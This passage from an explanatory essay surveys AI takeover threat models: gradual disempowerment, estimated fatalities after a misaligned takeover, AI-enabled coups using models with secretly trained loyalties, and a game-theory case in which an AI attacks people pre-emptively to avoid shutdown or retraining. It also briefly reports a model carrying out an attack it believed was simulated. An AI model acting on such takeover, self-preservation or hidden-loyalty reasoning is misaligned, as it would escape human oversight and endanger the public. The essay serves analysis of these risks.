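In August 2026 Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, published *Why do we need social singularity?*, the most detailed critique of these scenarios. Jedlička argues that both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh leave out a causal step. In their accounts, AI changes the economy and politics, and these changes then reinforce one another. Jedlička thinks they omit how people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight over it, which can slow or reverse the process. In systems theory terms, the scenarios contain positive feedback, which makes a change grow, but hardly any negative feedback, which holds it back.

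Jedlička's historical examples of resistance to technology include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recent ones include the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI, and people who try to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. He expects future societies to split between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence to it. The European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy might each slow or redirect the loss of human influence, so it seems unlikely to follow the same course worldwide.

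The "social singularity" of the title is a break in social life caused by the expectation of superintelligence. Enough people might act on that expectation to change how companies develop AI, or to stop them, before superintelligence exists. The prediction could then turn out to be false because people believed it.

Jedlička is right that the scenarios are too smooth. People are already resisting, as the opposition to data centres shows. But as Jedlička acknowledges, Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, and they expect security forces equipped with AI to keep it in check. Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud also predicted, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that many citizens would become something like full-time activists. If a government payment is their only income, they can get ahead only by persuading the government to give their group more. These activists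 would mostly be competing with each other.

Jedlička's examples also show that resistance can fail. The British government sent troops against the Luddites, and the machines stayed. Timing probably matters more than Jedlička allows. Hollywood's writers could strike effectively because the studios still needed their scripts. In the invented country, a general strike costs the government one-sixth as large a share of its revenue after the change as before it. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when many people may not yet see a reason for it. Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, that a suppressed revolt might entrench the existing order, and that the process could run as predicted for years before unrest broke out.

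### Attempts to measure the loss

Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the largest measurement so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The study used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that might lead people to believe something false about their situation, adopt moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. For example, some users asked Claude for every message in a romance, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending, and apparently sent what it wrote. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

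Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in this sample. Problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships and health. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. Users also rated the potentially disempowering conversations more favorably than average. This is some evidence that people will choose flattering advisers over honest ones, although users were rating single conversations and might judge differently after a year.

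The study measures something different from gradual disempowerment. A person can think clearly and act on their own values yet have no influence over their government, while someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice still has a vote and a job. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two, which they have not tested. In their account, people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams win and their work expresses the AI's judgements more than the people's, human values could lose influence in the economy even though humans still hold the jobs.

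No one has settled what to measure for a whole society, either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* calls for a formal definition and long-term tracking. It also repeats three research priorities from Kulveit and colleagues, which are distinguishing between helping people and displacing their influence, finding the thresholds beyond which that influence fails, and testing which remedies work. Some rough indicators would be easy to collect, such as the share of government revenue that comes from wages, how often officials overrule an AI's recommendation, and how long a hospital could operate without its AI systems. A fall in one indicator would not prove that people were losing influence, but it would be hard to dismiss several falling together for ten years.

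### When people could no longer reverse it

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. By this test, people can hand any amount of work to AI without being permanently disempowered, as long as they can still change the goals, the rules and who is in charge.

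By this test, the invented country has not reached the point of no return when wages supply a tenth of its revenue. A new government could still tax AI companies more, pay people to keep essential skills and require human approval for important decisions. The change becomes irreversible if elections no longer alter what the AI systems do, or if altering the systems would cut off food and power that nobody could restore by other means. A country may pass that point without knowing it, because an unused right looks the same whether or not it still works. A government could test its control by, for example, running a ministry without AI for a week, or reversing a decision that the systems recommended and checking that the reversal takes effect.

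Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction even if no AI wants anyone dead. People need land, energy, clean water and food, and AI-run companies could find more profitable uses for most of these. In the invented country, people's income has risen to 220 billion. If bidding by AI companies tripled the price of everything people buy, that income would buy about half of what 140 billion bought before, and people's disempowerment would be absolute, no longer just relative. A government that still answered to its citizens would control prices or reserve farmland, but one that didn't might let prices keep rising, and people would have fewer children and die sooner.

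Duvenaud describes how such an outcome might come to seem right. The resources that support one person could run perhaps millions of simulated beings that are more appealing and, by some standards, morally better, so keeping a "legacy human" alive could begin to look wasteful. This would require a very large change in moral opinion, and people would have to accept a conclusion that would kill them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would probably see this coming and try to prevent it. People have strong instincts against dying, and even loosely aligned AI systems should obey a demand to keep them alive.

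The step from lost influence to extinction is the weakest part of the account. It assumes that people lose influence so completely that they cannot get even the small share of a vastly richer economy that would feed them, and that nobody with power cares what happens to them. Lasting dependence, in which people still have enough to eat, requires far fewer assumptions.

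## What would happen to people under AI rule

If the five premises of the takeover argument hold, AI systems end up in power with most people still alive. This could happen in a week, or over decades in which people forget how to manage without the machines. What then happens to people depends mainly on whether the AI has a use for them, whether it fears them, and whether it cares about them even slightly.

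### Why an indifferent AI might kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". For example, an AI might cover the land with factories and power plants to get ever more computing power, until their waste heat made the planet too hot to grow crops and people starved.

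The AI might also kill people deliberately. Soares asks in *But why would the AI kill us?*, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" People who have built one superintelligence can build another, which might be strong enough to compete with the first.

In *Resources for Chapter 5*, a web page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares give two replies that cover most of the suggestions they have heard for why a superintelligence would keep people around. The first is that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so an AI with a job to do will find something better than a person to do it. The second is that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they grant that survival is possible, but compare it to the chance that a genius doctor saves someone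 who has drunk poison and leaves them paralysed.

The argument about threats applies less to a very powerful AI than to a weak one. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict. A very powerful one could make itself almost perfectly safe from people using less than a trillionth of its resources, so it would gain hardly anything by killing them. But a weak AI would need human allies, at least for a time, and could lose them by killing on a large scale.

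### Why it might spare them

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. If the AI planned to spread through space, the delay would reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI would not spare the Earth just because doing so took little of its energy. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for light to reach the Earth would use up about 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77, the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune, which Arnault does not give to everyone who asks.

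Yudkowsky is right that an AI would not have a reason to spare people just because doing so would take few of its resources. But almost any billionaire would pay $77 to save eight billion lives, because almost any billionaire cares about other people at least a little. The disagreement is therefore about whether an AI would have even a very weak reason to keep people alive. Such a reason could come from several sources.

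The AI might spare people because training gave it a slight concern for them, or because someone else might reward it for doing so. Greenblatt mentions that the reward could come from aliens the AI might meet one day, or through "acausal trade", in which two parties that can never communicate each help the other because each predicts that the other will reciprocate.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* makes a related argument. If people somewhere manage to build an aligned superintelligence, they could later use some of their wealth to run many simulations of societies on the verge of creating AI, and reward any AI that spared its people. An AI that had just taken power could not be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations. Since sparing people would take so few of its resources, it might do so just in case.

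The argument works only if the AI believes that the simulators exist and would reward restraint. The little evidence from real systems is discouraging. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, it went ahead with an attack it had recognised would be wrong on the real internet. However, it had no reason to expect a reward for restraint, so its behaviour is only a weak test of the argument.

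Greenblatt gives three reasons why even an AI with a slight concern for people might let them die. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal. Several AIs might be in an industrial race, in which any that slowed down to protect people would lose its share. Or the AI might never get round to protecting people, as people and organisations rarely get round to tiny tasks that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work.

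### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, the chance of human extinction from three causes combined would be about 25 percent. He also guesses that about half of the people now alive would die, on average across possible outcomes. "Death" here includes changes to a person that are about as bad as dying, such as rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI.

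| Cause | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| The AI's industrial expansion | 15% |
| The fighting, or killing to secure power | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction |
| An AI that actively wants people dead or drastically changed | 4% |

Greenblatt bases the first figure on two estimates, an about 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive and an about 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70 percent. Greenblatt raises this to 75 percent because the AI might care more than slightly or might not want to expand quickly. In the remaining 25 percent of cases, the expansion kills a large share of humanity, and in 15 percent it kills everyone.

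The three causes together give an extinction risk of about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half.

Greenblatt calls the essay low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. The structure of the calculation is more useful because it shows where people disagree. One commenter accepted most of the reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If 12 percent replaces Greenblatt's 85 percent, the chance that a slight motive saves people falls from 70 percent to about 10 percent, and extinction becomes the most likely result.

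The same reader doubted that training could give an AI the right kind of concern for people without also preventing the takeover. A half-successful attempt might produce an AI that valued something resembling people, such as crude simulations that praised it all day, and cared nothing for real people. This is a good reason not to assume that any trace of human values would help. But the reader's figure for concern acquired in training, about 1 percent, looks too low for systems trained on so much human writing. During the summer's incidents, Google's Gemini withdrew from companies' systems once it determined that they were real, and a few of the agents at OpenAI refused to attack. Nobody knows whether such tendencies would survive in a far more capable system.

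Greenblatt does not think the disagreement should change what people do now, because preventing a takeover would matter enormously whether it would kill 25 percent of people or 90 percent.

### Why a disaster is not yet extinction

If an AI shut down the world's electricity grids for a year, huge numbers of people in large cities would die, while a village that grew its own food without electricity might carry on much as before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore treats extinction as needing its own explanation. People live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so something that ruined the global economy would need a further mechanism to kill every survivor. Destroying civilisation's institutions would not be enough either, since people can live without them and perhaps rebuild them.

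The analysis splits the risk from a catastrophe into two factors:

risk of a permanent outcome through catastrophe = chance of the catastrophe × chance that people do not recover from it

With invented figures, a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe and a 10 percent chance of no recovery if one happens would give a 2 percent risk of a catastrophe without recovery. "No recovery" covers extinction, the permanent loss of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. Permanent outcomes reached without a catastrophe, as in gradual disempowerment, have to be counted separately. A long delay does not prove that a loss is permanent, since people who have failed to rebuild after a century might still do so in the next.

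A successful takeover would greatly increase the second factor. Survivors of a war or a pandemic can start rebuilding at once, but under an AI that kept power, they could rebuild only what it allowed. Their loss of control could be permanent even if nobody else died.

Extinction would still require something that also killed the people in the self-sufficient village. The side effect that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would kill them because it would make the whole planet too hot to live on. An AI that hunted down survivors could also kill them. A power failure or an AI in charge of the world's armies is not enough on its own to explain why everyone would die.

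### Three ways to lose power

If people survived, they could be powerless in different ways. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes power over others, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, from power to achieve things. Power over others always leaves someone subject to it, but one person can gain power to achieve things without taking it from anyone else. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may become rich and influential while also giving other people longer lives in which to pursue their own plans. Instrumental convergence is about power to achieve things, so it does not directly follow that a powerful AI would leave people powerless. Bales asks when it would, and describes three forms of disempowerment.

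Domination is illegitimate power over people. Suppose an AI controls the world's electricity and makes every adult spend one day a month maintaining its data centres by threatening to cut off anyone who refuses. It leaves all other decisions to their parliaments, and people live well, but the AI still dominates them.

Incapacitation means losing the ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter and forming social ties. Thousands of escaped AI systems, each with a modest goal, might together take so much water and electricity that people in several countries could no longer farm or heat their homes. Bales compares such systems to locusts. The systems would not give anyone orders or try to steer civilisation, which governments elsewhere would continue to shape.

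Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the direction of the future. In Bales's example, people keep the Earth and run a flourishing society on it, while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People on Earth need not be poor or take orders from a machine, but they have no say in almost everything that happens in the galaxy.

All three together would be far worse. Bales thinks this combination is most plausible if AIs have goals without limits of time or scale. A trading system with the goal of making as much money as possible, forever, might try to extract all the work it could from people and treat even minor interference as a threat. Bales finds the arguments for expecting such goals speculative.

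### Forced service

An AI that needed human labour would have a strong reason to keep people alive, but not necessarily free. After a takeover, it might control the world's computers but have very few robots. It would then need people to mine copper, repair power lines and run chip factories, and it could threaten to withhold food or electricity from anyone who refused.

An AI would force people to work for it only if its abilities fell in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where it is powerful enough to coerce them but cannot do the work better itself. The zone may not exist, since any AI able to overpower humanity might also be able to manage without human labour. But abilities can be uneven. An AI might be superb at hacking and persuasion long before it had machines for physical work such as climbing a pylon, and until then it could have both the power to coerce people and a reason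 to.

How long an AI would need human labor depends mostly on how fast machines could build more machines. Around 3.6 billion people work today. An AI that started with a million robots, each able to replace one worker, would have to double that number about 12 times to replace them all. This would take 12 years if the number doubled every year, or three years if it doubled every three months. Forced service therefore seems likely to be temporary, unless robots turn out to be very hard to build or the AI wants human servants for their own sake.

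Force might also be a poor way to get the work done. People under coercion can sabotage a factory or try to shut the AI down, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. Bales points out that buying another country's goods is often cheaper than invading it. An AI could pay wages instead, and people might then live rather well. But an employer that controlled all the jobs and food could give orders without using force.

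An AI that no longer needed its forced workers would not necessarily free them, and it would have lost its only reason to feed them.

### Confinement, neglect and guardianship

An AI that wanted people alive but out of the way might confine them. In the mild version, it might close the chip factories and the most dangerous laboratories but otherwise leave people alone, much as governments already keep private citizens away from nuclear material.

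The harsh version could happen if an AI cared about people only a tiny amount. In Greenblatt's estimates, preserving the Earth takes more resources than keeping people alive in a shelter, and keeping only computer emulations of their brains takes the least. An AI willing to use only a few resources for human survival would choose one of the less demanding options. It might let the oceans boil and keep people in a sealed building, somewhat as Tegmark's zookeeper does. People could then survive but lose almost everything else they value.

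An AI that ignored people would leave them free to farm, hold elections and bring up children, at least until it wanted the Earth's sunlight. An expanding AI eventually would, so complete neglect would probably kill them. To survive, people would need the AI to leave them some sunlight deliberately, or to fear what they might do if it did not. Bales suggests that people with sufficiently destructive weapons, which could still fire after a surprise attack, might make taking the Earth more trouble than it was worth.

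People who survived this way might still regret what they had lost. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if humanity received only a tiny share of the universe's resources, no person could ever grow to match the strongest AIs, because a given amount of matter can do only so much computing. This loss would affect every later generation too, though it may seem remote to someone who wants a house and a healthy family.

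Under benevolent guardianship, an AI would rule in people's interests. It might cure their diseases, stop their wars and give them interesting things to do. A lecture at Gresham College compares possible lives alongside AI to those of animals. Dogs gradually moved nearer to the campfire without anyone forcing them, and gave up the freedom of wolves for warmth and food. Cats live with people but can ignore them or leave. Reptiles have some choice, but only inside an enclosure someone else designed. People under a guardian would live like the dogs, much as Butler imagined, unless it let them refuse its help and leave, as cats can.

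### Whether kind rule is still subjugation

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of computers taking control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Sparrow (2023) argues that even this outcome would be a disaster, because people would still be pets even if their owners were kind.

Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. For Pettit, being free requires not being dominated, whereas many people think it requires only that nobody interferes with you. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the party interfering to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes is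 still not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

On this view, laws can be compatible with freedom if citizens can challenge them and, as a last resort, overthrow the government. Pettit also offers an "eyeball test", which free people pass because they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks people would fail this test with a superintelligence. They would have every reason to keep it happy, as a dog tries to please its owner, and would struggle to plan while wondering how it might react.

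Sparrow argues that an AI ruler would dominate people even if it had done exactly what they wanted for 200 years, asked them before every important decision and never overruled them, because nothing would stop it if it changed its mind. To avoid dominating them, it would have to be unable to act against their interests, even if it were guaranteed never to want to harm them. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives permanently would also be dangerous if its idea of people's interests were slightly wrong. But Sparrow admits that republican ideas about freedom are hard to apply to a ruler guaranteed never to want anything bad.

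Suppose an AI governs less well. It sometimes ignores public opinion and makes expensive mistakes, but every four years people can vote to remove it, and it complies. By Pettit's standard they are freer under this ruler, even though they get what they want less often. But it is hard to make the vote count against something much cleverer than the voters. The vote would offer little protection if the AI could talk most people out of removing it, or if every hospital stopped working on the day it left.

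Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also apply to an all-powerful and perfectly good God, who could interfere in people's lives without their consent and whom they could not overthrow or meet as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should therefore hope that God does not exist, which many people would find hard to accept.

Luck thinks people should want as much freedom as possible, but not so much that nobody could stop them from doing something terrible. In one of Luck's stories, a decadent future humanity decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. A friendly superintelligence that can never act against human interests allows the slaughter, so one that can override people and prevent it seems clearly better. Parents likewise have power over their children that the children cannot check, and few people think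 parents should give it up.

Luck's examples show only that the benefits of domination can outweigh its drawbacks. The comparison with parents is also weaker than it looks, because children eventually run their own lives, whereas people might remain under a superintelligence forever. And someone has to judge whether the ruler is interfering for the right reasons. If only the AI is clever enough to tell, people have to trust its judgment of itself. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

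A more direct reply to Sparrow is that domination is bad only if it makes people's lives worse, for instance by putting them at risk or making them afraid. The fear might fade after a century of gentle treatment. Nearly five million children under five die every year, mostly from causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat. If an AI guardian saved them, most of their parents would probably consider the loss of political freedom minor by comparison.

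The risk is harder to dismiss on welfare grounds. If people could not remove the guardian, their welfare would depend entirely on its goals staying the same. Even someone who cared only about welfare would therefore prefer a guardian that people could remove to an equally competent one that they could not. But that person might well prefer a permanent, kind guardian to the present world.

An AI that treats people kindly still subjugates them if they can neither contest its rule nor leave, however happy they are. But they would not necessarily be worse off than people are today.

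### Whether people and AIs could share power

People might avoid both extinction and subjugation by reaching a settlement with AI systems while people still had something to offer. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They propose giving capable AI systems some basic legal rights, such as the right to own property, make contracts and sue, because they think this would make people safer, whether or not AIs can suffer.

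Salib and Goldstein start from a conflict in which people and an AI each have reason to strike first. People might shut the AI down or retrain it to have different goals, and the AI might try to disempower them before they can. The payoffs below are invented but have the structure Salib and Goldstein describe. The first number in each pair is what people get, and the second is what the AI gets.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
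|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people keep the peace, the AI gets a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If people attack, it gets 1 by attacking too and 0 by keeping the peace. The AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever people do, and the same is true of people. Both sides attack and get 1 each, although peace would have given them 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

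Trade can change the outcome. Suppose each side gains a further 5 from trading with the other in peacetime. Peace is then worth 8 to each, more than the 5 from a surprise attack. But the AI will count on these gains only if it can keep what it earns. If its owners can take its wages or switch it off when the job is done, a promise of payment is worth little. Legal rights would make the promise believable, but they would not remove all danger. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so each would also have to trust the other to keep the peace.

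The bargain holds as long as trade adds more than 2 to the AI's payoff. If the gain falls to 1, peace is worth only 4, and the AI does better by attacking again.

Whether the gain would fall that far depends partly on economics. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can benefit from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI's robot can produce 100 designs or make 50 repairs, while a person can produce one design or make five repairs. The robot gives up two designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design. If the AI pays the person the value of one design for each repair, both are better off.

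However, this reasoning assumes that the person will still be alive. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that it might make more sense for an AI to get rid of people and use the resources that sustain them to produce more AI labour. If the land and energy that support one worker could run another robot, the AI would get 50 repairs an hour from them instead of five. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage high enough to live on. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Arnault, who will not pay $77 for a biscuit he can buy for less elsewhere, however much he wants one.

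A legal agreement might not survive such a change. Cherokee warriors helped Andrew Jackson win the Battle of Horseshoe Bend in 1814, when the United States needed allies. By 1830 the United States no longer needed the Cherokee, and Jackson, then president, signed the Indian Removal Act. Later that decade, soldiers forced most of the Cherokee off land that treaties had guaranteed them, even though the Cherokee had kept their side of the agreements.

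People might last longer as partners to AIs if they had something to offer besides work. If several AIs were competing, people could ally with some against others. The AIs might also respect human property because they relied on the same courts to protect their own, although they could agree to make an exception for people if it benefited them all. But having many AIs could also weaken people's position. Bales cites a study which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many partners can make it more likely because each country has less to lose from fighting any one of them. Similarly, an AI that could buy everything it needed from other AIs would have little to lose from a war with people.

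## Rule by a few people through AI

Even if developers solve alignment and every AI system does what its operators want, most people could still end up without a say, because the operators might be a president and a handful of officials, or the executives of a single company. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) considers "AI enabling a small group of humans to gain power" a more likely threat than the fights between AI and humanity shown in films. In one of its examples, an army of robot soldiers tempts a country's leaders to take over the government.

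### The people a ruler needs

Nobody can seize a country alone. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained the president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into Moscow. They needed troops to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was organising resistance, but the elite unit they picked held back, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Rulers and people trying to seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. In a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this safeguard. If AI systems could fly drones, run ministries and watch the population, human refusal would matter much less. This could happen well before the state stopped depending on its citizens in general, because a few thousand people in the right posts can determine whether a coup succeeds.

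AI would also make a plot easier to keep secret. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a traditional coup needs many conspirators, while a small group could run one with highly advanced AI. If each conspirator had an independent 2 percent chance of giving the plot away, a plot with 200 conspirators would stay secret less than 2 percent of the time, while one with five would stay secret about 90 percent of the time.

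Human soldiers also watch one another when deciding whether to join a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research that treats a coup as a coordination problem, in which units are more likely to comply if the plotters seem to be in control and to have support. In Spain in February 1981, many officers waited to see which side would win, and most stayed loyal after the king condemned the coup on television. A thousand copies of one AI model would not wait in this way if they had all learned to obey the same person.

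### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues describe three conditions that would make such a coup easier. One is that AI systems are openly loyal to a leader. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that follows the leader's orders rather than the law. This might look like ordinary modernisation, with each purchase saving money. But the soldiers had sworn an oath to the constitution, and the AI that replaced them might be instructed only to obey the commander-in-chief.

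Another method is hidden loyalty, where someone with access to training makes a model serve them secretly while behaving normally in every test. An army might then buy the model without knowing who it would obey in a crisis. If the model also helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Inspectors could miss a planted loyalty, just as they could miss a goal that arose by accident. A president can demand loyalty openly, so this method would mainly suit a company insider or a foreign spy.

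The last is exclusive access to the strongest systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next AI system. Without oversight, they could start using it to gain power for themselves. The system might plan for them, break into computers and design weapons while everyone else, including the government, still relied on older models. Their advantage would depend on how far ahead the new model was, and an intelligence explosion could quickly widen that lead.

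The argument that a few people could seize power through AI is weakest on physical force. Software can't occupy a parliament, and a company secretly building a robot army would need factories, which are hard to hide. A head of state already has an army and needs AI only to replace the people in it who might refuse orders. A coup from inside a government therefore needs less new technology than one from inside a company, unless the company's systems already run the army's weapons.

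### Power without a coup

A small group might not need to overthrow anyone to take control. In one future Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, Americans still hold elections, and the candidate offering the best material benefits wins. People go along with this because they are getting rich. Behind the scenes, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else hears and believes. This resembles gradual disempowerment, except that identifiable people have the influence that others have lost. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research showing that democracies today also erode more often through elected leaders expanding their own powers than through classic coups.

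AI may change whose support rulers need in existing dictatorships. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire 2026) argues that dictators depend on party officials, military officers and other insiders, who can remove them from power. When those insiders are strong, a ruler may repress outsiders to keep the insiders happy. Mexico's presidents, for example, cracked down on an opposition they had long tolerated, to compensate their party's elite for economic reforms that threatened its influence.

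Kaire suspects that AI could weaken such elites in China. Xi Jinping has put one of his closest allies in charge of a new commission that oversees science and technology, and the state has promoted AI firms that share his priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. If the people who grow rich from AI owe their success to Xi, he could rely on them more and on the old elite less. Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this goes. On Kaire's theory, a ruler with weak elites has one less reason to repress outsiders, so the change might make some of them safer, but it would also weaken the people best placed to remove the ruler.

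### False alarms and missed threats

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that AI gives autocrats secure control. A system that predicts who will cause trouble needs a threshold for flagging people. If the threshold is low, the system flags many innocent people, who then have a grievance, but raising it means missing real opponents.

Because active dissidents are rare, even an accurate system for detecting them raises mostly false alarms. In a population of a million with ten real threats, a system that is right 99 percent of the time would flag nearly all ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people. Citizens also learn to avoid whatever gets them flagged, and local officials adjust the data to please their superiors. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly stopped bank customers from travelling to a protest by turning their Covid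 health codes red. This worked for a time, but people learned that the codes were being used for political purposes.

Anastasopoulos and Lian think better AI cannot solve this problem. This is true of a single automated test, but a government with a large AI workforce could investigate everyone the test flagged. If a second check were also 99 percent accurate and made different mistakes, it would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to about 100, though in practice the two systems would probably share some mistakes. The backlash from wrongful arrests also matters less to a ruler whose police and soldiers cannot refuse orders.

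In their account of Iran, AI surveillance cameras that detected women without a hijab did not prevent the uprising of January 2026, in which millions of people protested. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. It still needed thousands of people willing to shoot, a need that Davidson and colleagues expect AI to remove.

### A human ruler compared with an AI ruler

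After an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group decides how people live and AI carries out the decisions, whereas after an AI takeover, an AI makes the decisions itself. An ordinary citizen might notice little difference, since both are forms of domination in which people can't vote the ruler out. But a human ruler may have old friends, a religion or a wish for admiration that other people could appeal to.

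A human ruler also shares at least some values with other people. Almost any dictator would want people to exist, if only to have someone to rule, so extinction is much less likely than under an AI that is indifferent to people. A dictator's children might also be kinder, and they would inherit a world that still had people and forests.

But human values include cruelty and revenge. In his 2008 chapter *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan estimates that twentieth-century totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians. Only a small fraction of the brutality was needed to keep power. Its main purpose was to turn ordinary people with their own concerns into willing servants of their rulers. An AI that wanted only land and electricity would have no reason to care whether people loved it. So rule by a human may be safer for humanity's survival but worse for many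 of the people living under it.

### Whether the regime could end

The main totalitarian regimes did not last long. War ended Hitler's after 12 years. Soviet leaders killed far fewer of their own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping relaxed control over Chinese life after Mao's death. In a passage from the chapter quoted by Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether the short duration of these regimes was inherent or a matter of luck. If it was luck, a later regime might learn from their failures and last indefinitely.

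Caplan thinks how long a totalitarian regime lasts depends mainly on succession, because it can outlive its founder only if the next leaders also believe in it. But a regime that competes with freer states must let its future leaders learn from abroad or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. He therefore sees two main dangers: technology that solves the succession problem, and movement towards a world government, which would leave a totalitarian regime with no freer rivals to learn from or fall behind.

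AI could help a regime manage succession. A ruler could have AI systems test possible heirs for loyalty over many years. (Caplan himself suggested, in another passage on Econlib, that a regime might screen its citizens by genetic testing, because political views are partly inherited.) If AI did the scientific research, the regime could keep up with its rivals without sending its brightest young people abroad. The ruler could also order the AI to enforce the regime's laws forever, so that no successor could reverse course, as Deng did after Mao. But the AI would then be interpreting a dead person's instructions, and the regime's subjects might find it hard to say whether a human or a machine was ruling them.

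AI would also make defection less dangerous to the regime. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says totalitarian states have typically fallen through war, resistance or failed succession. Resistance often succeeds when soldiers or officials change sides, but the AI systems that replaced them might not. Another country could still defeat the regime in a war, unless the regime governed the world or had an overwhelming military lead.

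A regime needs to remove nearly all of these causes of collapse to last very long. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year it has a 1 percent chance of falling in a war, a 1 percent chance of falling to resistance, and a 2 percent chance of collapsing through defection or a failed succession. It would last about 25 years on average. If AI removed every risk except war, it would last about 100 years on average, longer than the Soviet Union did, but would have only about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting that long, its total risk would have to be below 0.07 percent a year.

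Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years, according to Econlib (2008). 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both figures are guesses, and Caplan made his before there was any AI that could do an official's work.

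### Obedience and refusal

An AI that perfectly obeys its operators will not take over by itself, but it will help them seize power if they tell it to. If a general orders the army's AI to arrest the members of parliament, it will arrest them. Developers could instead train AI to refuse unlawful orders, as armies expect human soldiers to do, but people would then have less control over it.

The conflict is less severe if an AI system can refuse an order without resisting correction. A system that refuses to arrest members of parliament but lets people retrain it or switch it off limits only their ability to direct it. It could not take power by refusing, though a country might still suffer if the AI running its defences refused orders during an invasion.

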